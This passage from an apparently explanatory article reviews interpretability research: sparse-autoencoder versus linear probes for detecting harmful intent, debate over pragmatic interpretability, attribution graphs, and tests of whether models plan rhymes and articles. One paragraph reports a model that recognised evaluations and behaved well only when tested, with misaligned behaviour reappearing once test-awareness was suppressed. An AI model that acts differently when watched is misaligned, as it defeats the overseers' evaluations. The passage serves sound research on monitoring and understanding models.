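The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the main model in the 113-task study, and the probes again worked best at layer 20. Taking each feature's highest activation across the prompt gave the best results overall, but using only the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn did about as well. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information about harmful content at that marker, which would explain why pooling across the prompt helped them less than it had helped Anthropic's researchers on bioweapons.

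### A near-perfect baseline

The ordinary linear probe made almost no mistakes, even on the OOD prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. SAE probes with about 20 features fitted it and did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources, and five features were enough to close most of the gap. But the SAE probes did distinctly worse on the OOD prompts, where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage.

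One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on general text, which didn't include the model's chat replies. Smith and colleagues therefore fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the ordinary probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data gave similar results, as did resetting some features before fine-tuning or adding the probing prompts to the fine-tuning data.

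They also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. The table gives the AUC for these probes, calculated by subtracting the reported drops in AUC from the ordinary probe's scores.

| Input to the linear probe | Training prompts | New prompts, same sources | OOD prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Reconstruction, original SAE | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.951 |
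| Reconstruction, fine-tuned SAE | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.960 |

On the OOD prompts, the reconstructions lowered the AUC by 0.048 with the original SAE and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned one. At an AUC of 0.951, the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair out of 20. The ordinary probe does so in at most about one in 1,000.

The baseline was so strong that no SAE probe could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. Smith and colleagues had said beforehand that nearly matching the baseline with a clearly different method would also count in favour of SAEs.

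Detecting harmful intent remains difficult despite the baseline's score. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested linear probes for harmful requests in four model families and found that, on an independent set of prompts, they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another. AUC can hide this problem because it measures only how a probe ranks prompts, and a working monitor also needs a threshold.

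### Can a probe do better with less information?

An SAE computes its reconstruction ĥ from the activation h alone, so any classifier of ĥ is also a classifier of h, with the SAE as its first step. The best possible classifier of reconstructions therefore can't beat the best possible classifier of activations. It also can't distinguish two activations that have the same reconstruction.

A reader made this point in the comments on the post, and added that SAEs are "basically linear", so an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions that an ordinary linear probe can. That second claim is not true in general, because the SAE applies a ReLU. A counterexample is the XOR toy from the first section with an SAE whose features are ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1).

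| Activation (a, b) | Reconstruction | Does a differ from b? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | No |

The reconstruction no longer distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1). But a linear probe that adds its two coordinates has an AUC of 1, compared with 0.5 on the original activation. An SAE this inaccurate would be a bad one, but the example shows that losing information can help a linear probe if that information interfered with the probe.

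Smith and colleagues hoped for this kind of benefit. They distinguish three things that a probe can learn from its training data: noise, which does not recur even in new examples from the same source; spurious correlations, which hold only in that source; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. Both kinds of probe did almost perfectly on new prompts from the same sources, so noise was not the problem, and the out-of-distribution results depended on how far each probe relied on spurious correlations.

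The researchers had assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and that SAEs would have features for them. A sparse probe would then pick out those features, while an ordinary probe could also add up many faint cues about where a prompt came from. They offer four explanations for why this failed:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts.
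- The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts in a distorted form.
- The SAEs may have no features for some of the relevant directions.
- Spurious correlations may have features that are just as good as those for the true signal.

They suspect a mixture. Better SAEs could fix the second and third problems, but the first could affect even a perfect SAE.

The researchers' own data contained a clear example of the fourth problem. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts included questions. A sparse probe would readily have used that feature. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, which also helped the ordinary probe. They acknowledge that the results therefore somewhat understate the value of SAEs, though Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that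 ordinary probes can also expose faults of this kind.

A probe trained on SAE reconstructions can use every feature at once, so a limit on the number of features cannot explain its drop in performance on out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. Smith and colleagues take the drop as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. But the information may survive, and the probe may have learned a direction that works only for the training sources. Training a probe on reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on others would help distinguish these cases. If its AUC rose to 0.999, the reconstructions would still contain the information.

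### Marks and Nanda on what the test measured

The result led to an exchange on the social network X. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, said people had hoped SAEs would find unknown concepts, represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. He thought finding unknown concepts was still promising. The team had tested the other two, he said, and a complete, crisp decomposition "should have worked better".

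Marks disagreed that sparse probing tests either of them. He thought sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

Marks also objected to counting the winning linear probe as an interpretability method. He argued that if researchers use a probe only as a classifier and don't use the direction it finds, it belongs with the non-interpretability baselines. SAEs still lose under this classification, but Marks thinks a win for such a baseline should make researchers less confident that the task needs interpretability at all, rather than lead them to blame SAEs in particular.

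Nanda replied that harmful intent is a task people care about, so losing to linear probes still counts against SAEs if the case for them is practical. He would have been happy with a close second, but thought the size of the gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". He added that the probing result was only one reason for the team's change of direction. Other uses of SAEs had failed, including making models unlearn information. SAEs also missed some features altogether, and others that they did find often stayed inactive on text where they should have activated. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. His own team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved.

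The gap would be serious for a monitor that checks huge numbers of mostly harmless prompts, because it would misrank one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000. But an AUC of 0.95 on unfamiliar prompts is still high, and some single features from the fine-tuned SAEs performed almost as well as the ordinary probe. So the gap is better evidence that SAEs were poorly suited to this task than that they failed to learn anything close to the concept of harmful intent.

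The reader who raised the information argument also explained how an SAE could do worse on the benchmark by matching the model more closely. The model might use a concept that differs slightly from the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. The reader called this concept "schmarmful intent" and imagined a correlation of 0.98 between the two. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, although the model's concept is the one that matters for understanding the model. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse, so that the target would at least come from the model. But researchers could train an ordinary probe on refusals too, and success with either method would not show what causes the refusals. To find out, they would have to change the feature and see whether the model still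 refused.

Marks accepted one kind of out-of-distribution probing as a fair test of interpretability, in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use, as in SHIFT. Smith and colleagues had done something similar when they found the question-mark feature, but they corrected the data rather than the probe, so both methods being compared benefited.

### SAEs as a kind of clustering

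In a later comment on the post, Rajamanoharan compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. He no longer expected them to find the "true representational directions" of a model. Like clustering, they can give a quick first impression, but the groups may have odd gaps or boundaries that someone has to correct by hand. Once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method trained on labels will probably test it better.

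He therefore still saw a use for SAEs in generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether they did this better than methods that need less compute. Reading a model's outputs, for example, requires no access to its activations and no compute-intensive training beforehand. In his experience, such methods often gave good enough explanations, though he thought this might change with future models.

Marks largely agreed, and said he had been treating SAEs as "fancy clustering" all along. He had not fully appreciated how many people saw them as a step towards an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and he thought those people did need to change their views substantially. He expected that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful.

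### Do the doubts extend to transcoders?

Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs and related techniques, including transcoders and crosscoders (dictionaries that can span several layers), were unlikely to be game-changers any time soon, and might never be.

The harmful-intent experiment gives little direct support for this, because it did not include transcoders. Some of its lessons may well carry over, since transcoders also learn a limited set of sparse features without labels and so can also miss or distort a concept. But a transcoder is trained to predict what one MLP block adds to the residual stream. If information about harmful intent was already in the stream and the block left it unchanged, a good transcoder would not need to reproduce it. It could therefore be a worse detector than an SAE and still describe the block's computation accurately. To test that description, researchers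 would have to trace a refusal through the transcoder's features and then intervene on the model to check that it follows the same path.

The team returned to the question in December 2025, in a footnote to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It wrote that the lessons about SAEs probably apply to transcoders and crosscoders, which it had found to have "similar strengths and weaknesses". This experience is relevant but separate from the evidence of the harmful-intent result. In another footnote, the team notes that one discovery it credits to SAEs, that a model plans ahead, actually came from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers.

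### Judging methods by tasks

*A Pragmatic Vision* announced that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks in near-complete detail. The team would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of future, more capable AI, and measure progress on "proxy tasks" that researchers can attempt with current models. It also recommended trying simple methods, such as prompting and linear probes, before complicated ones.

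The team's main reason was its own experience with SAEs. For months, it had tried to reduce their reconstruction error while keeping them sparse. Zero error would have been ideal but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. The team felt it learned much more once it tried SAEs on tasks, because the results could prove its predictions wrong. It had predicted that sparse SAE probes would generalise better, and they mostly did not. The post mentions one partial exception, in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

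In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said the tasks had taught him that SAEs were "actually pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but worked less well than simpler methods when he already knew which concept he wanted to detect or change.

His example of a simple method that worked came from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate had dropped to 0 per cent because the model had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. SAEs did not beat this method. The DeepMind team notes that the subtracted vector might itself contain concepts related to misalignment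 and so cause some of the bad behaviour, though it thinks this is unlikely in this case.

The team accepts successful predictions about interventions as proxy tasks, as well as classification. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating it should stop the model from refusing. A circuit could pass this kind of test even if its features made poor detectors. Harmful-intent detection is a narrower test, and the general argument for proxy tasks does not show that it is a good test of circuits.

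Marks also wants researchers to demonstrate practical uses, but he is more selective about which tasks they choose. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, he argues that an insight gains support when researchers use it to solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy problem. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, he adds that standard machine learning is better suited to problems that people can readily detect from behaviour. By these criteria, detecting harmful intent was an unpromising task for SAEs, since people could label the prompts and an ordinary classifier could learn from the labels.

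### Replies to the pragmatic approach

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that a focus on impact within about ten years could steer people away from important science. He pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Other commenters welcomed the change. One long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thought its disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

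Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that full understanding is worth pursuing because it would help people tell when a safety method is about to stop working. He also argued that researchers can measure progress without downstream tasks, by testing a circuit's faithfulness, meaning whether it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests he knows of, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

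As evidence of progress, Gao compares a well-known circuit from 2022, which had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, with recent circuits that explain behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because the recent circuits come from models that his team trained to be easier to interpret. A commenter doubted that anyone could fully understand a large model, since hidden structure anywhere in it might invalidate an explanation. The commenter also asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic interpretability if the aim was only to get more reliable answers.

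Gao's tests measure whether the proposed parts account for the model's behaviour, which the harmful-intent experiment did not measure. The tests don't establish that the explanation is useful. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh describes understanding and practical improvement as two scoreboards, and worries that researchers who try to keep both will end up looking only at the practical one.

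Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that success on a proxy task justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would work on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They apply the same reasoning to failures. They attribute the poor performance of SAE probes under distribution shift in the 113-task study to a problem of "identification" rather than to SAEs as such, because the training data had not determined which features should generalise.

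That defence is harder to apply to the harmful-intent result. The ordinary probe learned from the same labelled prompts and generalised, so those prompts were enough for at least one method. The SAEs' own training could still be underconstrained, because many different dictionaries can achieve similar reconstruction error and sparsity. In that case, more labelled prompts might not help much, and researchers would need to change how they train the SAEs.

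## Planning ahead, decoded by probes and tested with circuits

Reading a concept with a probe was enough to detect harmful prompts, but it isn't enough to show planning, because information about a later word is a plan only if the model acts on it. Language models produce one token at a time, but a model that has to rhyme, or to choose between "a" and "an", would do better if it had already picked a later word. Researchers have looked for such plans with both probes and circuits, and the two methods have supported different conclusions.

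### Six attributes of an unwritten text

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's activations for a prompt, before the model had written any of its response. The probes predicted six attributes of that response: its length, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story, the option chosen at the end of an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would be correct.

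These probes were small nonlinear MLPs, and adding hidden units stopped improving them before 128. They predicted all six attributes better than chance in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they also worked, though less accurately, on a second dataset for each task. Dong and colleagues concluded that the models plan their responses. By their definition, any non-trivial prediction from the prompt's activations counts as planning.

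That definition is too broad. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. When the model is at 2, a probe could predict that it will output 10 four steps later, but the model only has to add 2 each time. The probe results for some of the six attributes could have a similar explanation. A hard maths problem tends to need a long solution, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model does not yet represent any of them. The probe's success on a second dataset doesn't rule this out, because difficulty predicts length there too.

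### How to build an attribution graph

Most of the circuit evidence on planning relies on a method from Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method first replaces the model's MLP blocks with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later ones.

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with transcoders, and the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, they therefore add error nodes for the difference between the transcoders' outputs and the MLPs', much as Marks and colleagues did with SAEs. These nodes feed into later ones but have no inputs of their own, because the method provides no way to trace what produced the errors.

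Two nonlinear steps, attention and layer normalisation, still separate one feature from the next. The method records what both did on this prompt and freezes them at those values. The total input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and they measure direct effects, meaning effects that do not pass through another feature. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is

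A(s→t) = a · w, where w = Σ dᵀJe

Here a is the activation of s, d is the vector that s adds to the residual stream at a given layer, and e is the vector that t uses to read the stream. The matrix J describes how the frozen attention and normalisation carry a change from s's token and that layer to t's token and layer. The sum covers the layers between s and t that s writes to.

For example, in the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", a "finance" feature on "records" might have an activation of 4 and write to a single layer, with d = (0.5, 0.2). The target is an "accountant" feature on "is", with e = (1, −0.5). One attention head connects the two tokens with an attention weight of 0.6. It copies the first coordinate and drops the second, so d arrives as (0.3, 0). Then w is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. If the target also receives 0.5 from a word embedding and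 −0.3 from an error node, its total input is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.4.

A real graph can have millions of edges, so the last step is to prune it. The algorithm divides the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same node. In the example, the finance feature's share is 1.2 out of 2.0, or 0.6. If the accountant feature supplies half of what enters the score for "an", the path through both has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The algorithm adds up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output to get that node's influence, then keeps the most influential nodes. On a prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, and the graph accounted for a 0.70 share of the important nodes' inputs. A more lenient setting left 236 nodes and raised that share to 0.87.

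With the error nodes included, the unpruned graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but the model may have computed it differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated features in the real model and compared the results with the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When they compared larger sets of changes, the predictions were reasonable one layer later but much worse over many layers. A graph is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test with interventions.

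### The rabbit experiment

Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion study. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found important features on the newline between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit". This suggests that the model considered rhymes in advance, rather than choosing one only when it reached the end of the line.

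*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the interventions that followed. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with other rhymes, such as "habit", much more often. The words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer makes a comparison. The researchers could also make the line end in "green", which didn't rhyme, by injecting a feature for that word.

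The change in the earlier words is the best evidence of a plan, because choosing the rhyme at the last moment would not explain why the model dropped the comparison. Suppressing and injecting features had an effect only at the newline, which is also consistent with planning.

In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. This shows that Haiku can write towards an imposed word, but not how often it plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the model had not planned or because the transcoder lacked the right features. Maar and colleagues note that the evidence came from a few examples in one closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment.

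An attempt to repeat the rhyming experiment on two small open models shows how much the position of an intervention matters. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) reported a replication on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one Gemma example, suppressing features for the natural rhyme and injecting "around" gave that word a probability of 0.457 when done at one token, and about 0.00000005 when done at any other. But that token was the last one before the rhyming word, and changing a word just before the model outputs it is not evidence of planning ahead. Jacopin corrected the claim in July after testing the same intervention at the newline, where it had no effect in either model.

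### An accountant, so "an"

Hanna and Ameisen set two causal conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a word that causes it to output that word later, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to output earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and ablating a representation of "Austin" at the word "Texas" prevents that answer. This would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

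The researchers tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on incomplete sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Of the 458 incomplete sentences, 105 called for "an" and the rest for "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". Larger models did better on the "an" cases, but only the 14B model got more than 80 per cent of them right.

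The small models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task, some dogs leave a group and the model must continue "Now, there" with "is" or "are", depending on how many remain. Small models got the number right but wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

Attribution graphs for the 14B model contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which led to features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen then searched for planning features automatically. They counted a feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or responded to it in at least five of the feature's ten strongest examples. They set these features to zero where a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one.

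Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and boosting them made it much more likely, but almost only when the correct article was "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features matter most when a model has to overcome a tendency to predict the more common "a". Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. Far fewer planning features were active on the "an" sentences that those models got wrong, so the models seem to have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

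As a control, the researchers changed equal numbers of random features. Zeroing these occasionally hurt performance, but boosting them did not improve it. All the random features were active on the last word of the prompt, which makes this control fairer than the random ablation in the SHIFT experiment.

The vector that the "accountant" feature adds might raise the score of "an" directly rather than through other features. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed. The effects shrank sharply, and boosting the planning features now hurt as often as it helped, so these features must work largely through later ones, such as those for saying "a" or "an".

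Choosing "an" before "accountant" may not show planning, because the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word and simply be starting it. The researchers reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found similar results. Their Spanish version of the task, with "el" and "la", mostly failed because the models had few planning features for it. In ten Chinese sentences that needed particular measure words (comparable to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread"), swapping planning features between sentences produced the expected measure word in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, with larger models generally doing better. So there is good causal evidence that these models plan, but in most of these tasks they plan only a word or two ahead.

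### Testing the story animals

Hanna and Ameisen also re-examined the animal in a story, one of the attributes that Dong and colleagues had decoded. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained an MLP probe to predict the animal from the activation at the prompt's last token. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the probe had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer, similar to the original result. It scored close to 0.6 on Qwen-3 8B and 32B, and lower on the other Qwen-3 models.

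They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and overwrote the last token's activations at every layer in one prompt with those from the other. If the decoded information had determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. Every model tested did so less than 10 per cent of the time. In most cases the animal did not change.

This is strong evidence against a plan held only at the last token, where the probe had found the information. It doesn't exclude a plan elsewhere, because the patch didn't change the earlier tokens and the model could still read the opening of the first story from them. But Hanna and Ameisen have another reason to doubt that there was a plan. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing the fox.

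### Do open models plan their couplets?

The Qwen-3 models wrote couplets differently from Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60 per cent of the time. The larger models' graphs showed little sign of planning for most of the second line. Near its end, features that detect an approaching line ending became active, and the models attended back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound at that position then activated similar features in the second line.

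To change the rhyme at the end of the first line, the researchers multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new one by 7. The larger models then used the new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, so those features met the condition for forward planning.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took a model's original second line and the one it wrote under this steering, and removed the last word from each. They then had the steered model complete both. If the model had written the steered line to set up the new rhyme, it should have been better at completing that line with the rhyme than the original, but it did about equally well on both.

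There were hints of shorter plans in a few of the 14B model's graphs, where a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features during ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit the target word. Even so, only about 10 per cent of the 14B model's outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

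Maar and colleagues came to a more positive conclusion about 23 open models, including several from the Qwen-3 family. They steered the models without transcoders, by taking the difference between the average activations of lines ending in two different rhymes, such as "-ick" and "-ain", and adding 1.5 times that difference at a single token in a new prompt. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, although it worked less well in a few that already rhymed poorly.

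They tested backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply that word again. Without the first line, the model could infer the intended rhyme only from the rest of the second. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to their new rhymes about as often as unsteered lines led to theirs. In Gemma 2 9B, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in golden light", altering the line several words before the rhyme. Steering also changed the choice between "a" and "an" before the answer to a question in all 23 models.

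The two couplet tests measure different things. A line that ends in "sun and" makes "rain" likely, so a model that plans only two or three words ahead could pass Maar and colleagues' test. Hanna and Ameisen compared two lines while still pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a modest difference between the lines. They also changed only the rhyme features that their search rule found, and they say it missed many. Their negative result therefore does not rule out that Qwen-3 models prepare for rhymes, but neither study shows a Qwen-3 model shaping a whole line around its last word.

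### Decodable at the newline

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) offers the clearest comparison of the two methods, using both on the same models and task. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the last word of a couplet from the activation at the newline, about eight tokens earlier. As a control, they trained probes to predict a token eight places ahead in general text, and these did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

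In the largest Qwen-3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the rhyming word was much easier to decode at the newline than at the next token. The gap grew with model size in all three families. This looks like what we would expect if larger models select a rhyme at the end of a line.

Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, at either the last word of the first line or the newline. The table shows the percentage of completions that switched to the new rhyme with every layer patched at once. It includes Gemma 3 12B, where newline probes had also done better than probes at the next token.

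| Model | Patch at the last word (%) | Patch at the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended on the newline. In that model, patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30, just as patching the newline began to. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried most of the information from the last word to the newline. Replacing only what those heads carried changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, compared with 63 per cent for replacing the newline's whole activation at the best layer. These percentages are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but the differences between the models are very large. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B.

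Ma and Rui suggest that the probes could find the rhyme at the newline in the other models because the newline may attend to the word before it and pick up information that nothing later uses. These models may instead use the newline but rely more on the rhyming word, which a patch at the newline does not change. Patching both positions with conflicting rhymes could help separate these explanations. The probe scores alone would have suggested that all three families hold a usable plan at the newline.

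Even in Gemma 3 27B, the patching experiment shows only forward planning. The model could store a rhyme at the newline and not use it until the last word, and Ma and Rui did not test whether the rhyme affected the words in between.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Much of the computation in these rhyming circuits happens in attention, but attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed. In the example with invented numbers, the head's attention weight was fixed at 0.6. Suppose a third feature makes the head attend to "records", and ablating that feature would lower the weight to 0.1. The finance feature's contribution would then fall from 1.2 to 0.2, but the graph would contain no edge for this effect.

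The features that detect the approaching end of a line have an effect of this kind in Qwen-3, which Hanna and Ameisen had to establish with separate experiments. They suppressed those features, found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line dropped most, and redirected only those heads' attention to the start of the text. The models then rhymed much less often on couplets they had always rhymed before.

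Sometimes the step missing from an attribution graph is the one that explains the answer. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model identified B as correct, because that step had affected the answer by directing attention to the right option.

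Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this step. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the activation at the token that is looking, x, and the activation at the token it might look at, y:

score = xᵀWy

If x and y are each a sum of features, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. The largest terms suggest why the head attended where it did. In the question about the war, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing the feature on those tokens and adding it to the wrong options.

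The extension has drawbacks. Information can travel between two distant layers through an enormous number of sequences of attention heads, so the researchers used SAE features at every layer to break the paths into single steps. This makes each head's contribution easy to calculate, but it loses the linear paths through MLP blocks that transcoders provided. The scores also explain only part of the attention pattern, because how much a head attends to one token depends on the scores of the others. A head may attend to a token largely because something lowered the other scores, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand.

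## Truthfulness and toxicity probes traced back through the model

An attribution graph usually traces the score of the next token, which is very nearly a linear function of the final residual stream. A linear probe's score is a linear function of the stream at an earlier layer, so the same method can trace the probe's score instead. In August 2026, Palit and colleagues did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* and named the method Concept-Targeted Attribution (CTA). The resulting graph shows which features made a concept decodable on one prompt.

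Their example is a text that quotes a toxic message from a harassment report and breaks off after "The platform", which the model continues with "removed". An ordinary graph would show why the model chose "removed", while a CTA graph would show how the toxicity of the quoted message became readable inside the model. By comparing the two graphs for the same prompt, researchers can check whether the same features contribute to the probe's score and the model's output.

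### Two graphs for every prompt

Palit and colleagues traced probes for four concepts in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The toxicity probe came from pairs of toxic sentences and inoffensive paraphrases, the sentiment probe from film reviews, and the truthfulness probe from statements such as "The capital of Japan is Osaka". The reasoning probe contrasted questions that take several steps with trivia questions. Each probe's direction was the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. The researchers read each probe at the layer where the positive examples' average score rose most steeply.

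For each prompt, the researchers built one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token. They pruned each graph to the features that together explain 80 per cent of the influence on its target. Some features appeared only in the probe's graph, some only in the token's, and some in both. The researchers ablated each group in turn. The table gives the probe's average score after each ablation and, in brackets, the percentage of prompts on which the most likely next token changed.

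| Model and concept | Intact score | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0) | 101.8 (100) | 36.5 (38) |
| Gemma, sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0) | 28.7 (100) | 0.6 (30) |
| Gemma, reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0) | −20.9 (92) | −11.2 (17) |
| Gemma, truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25) | 41.8 (100) | 2.9 (67) |
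| Llama, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0) | 0.43 (100) | 0.67 (78) |
| Llama, sentiment | −0.47 | 2.40 (0) | −0.48 (100) | 0.45 (25) |
| Llama, reasoning | 0.60 | 0.39 (0) | 0.57 (100) | −0.33 (58) |
| Llama, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0) | 0.09 (100) | 0.08 (17) |

Toxicity on Gemma shows the pattern most clearly. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60 per cent without changing any tokens, and removing about 350 token-only features changed every token but hardly affected the score. (Gemma's reasoning scores start out negative because the probe rated every test prompt as lacking reasoning, so there a successful ablation moves the score up towards zero.)

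The truthfulness results fit this pattern less well. On Gemma, removing the probe-only features lowered the score by only 29 per cent and changed a quarter of the tokens. On Llama, there was almost nothing to trace. The truthfulness probe read layer 1, where it was right only 55.2 per cent of the time, and its graph had about 11 features that the token's graph lacked.

Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text use "causally non-overlapping circuits". The results in the last column are hard to reconcile with this. On Gemma, removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score slightly more than removing the larger probe-only group did, and almost eliminated the truthfulness score. The two graphs overlap, and for some concepts much of the probe's signal comes from the shared features.

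Llama's sentiment score changed from −0.47 to 2.40, which is about five times as far from zero, yet the paper describes this as a reduction in magnitude. The paper also reports using 50 prompts per concept for these tests, but 50 prompts can't produce rates of 17, 25 or 67 per cent. Some of the figures must therefore come from a different number of prompts, and 12 would fit every reasoning and truthfulness rate.

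### How much of the split comes from the selection

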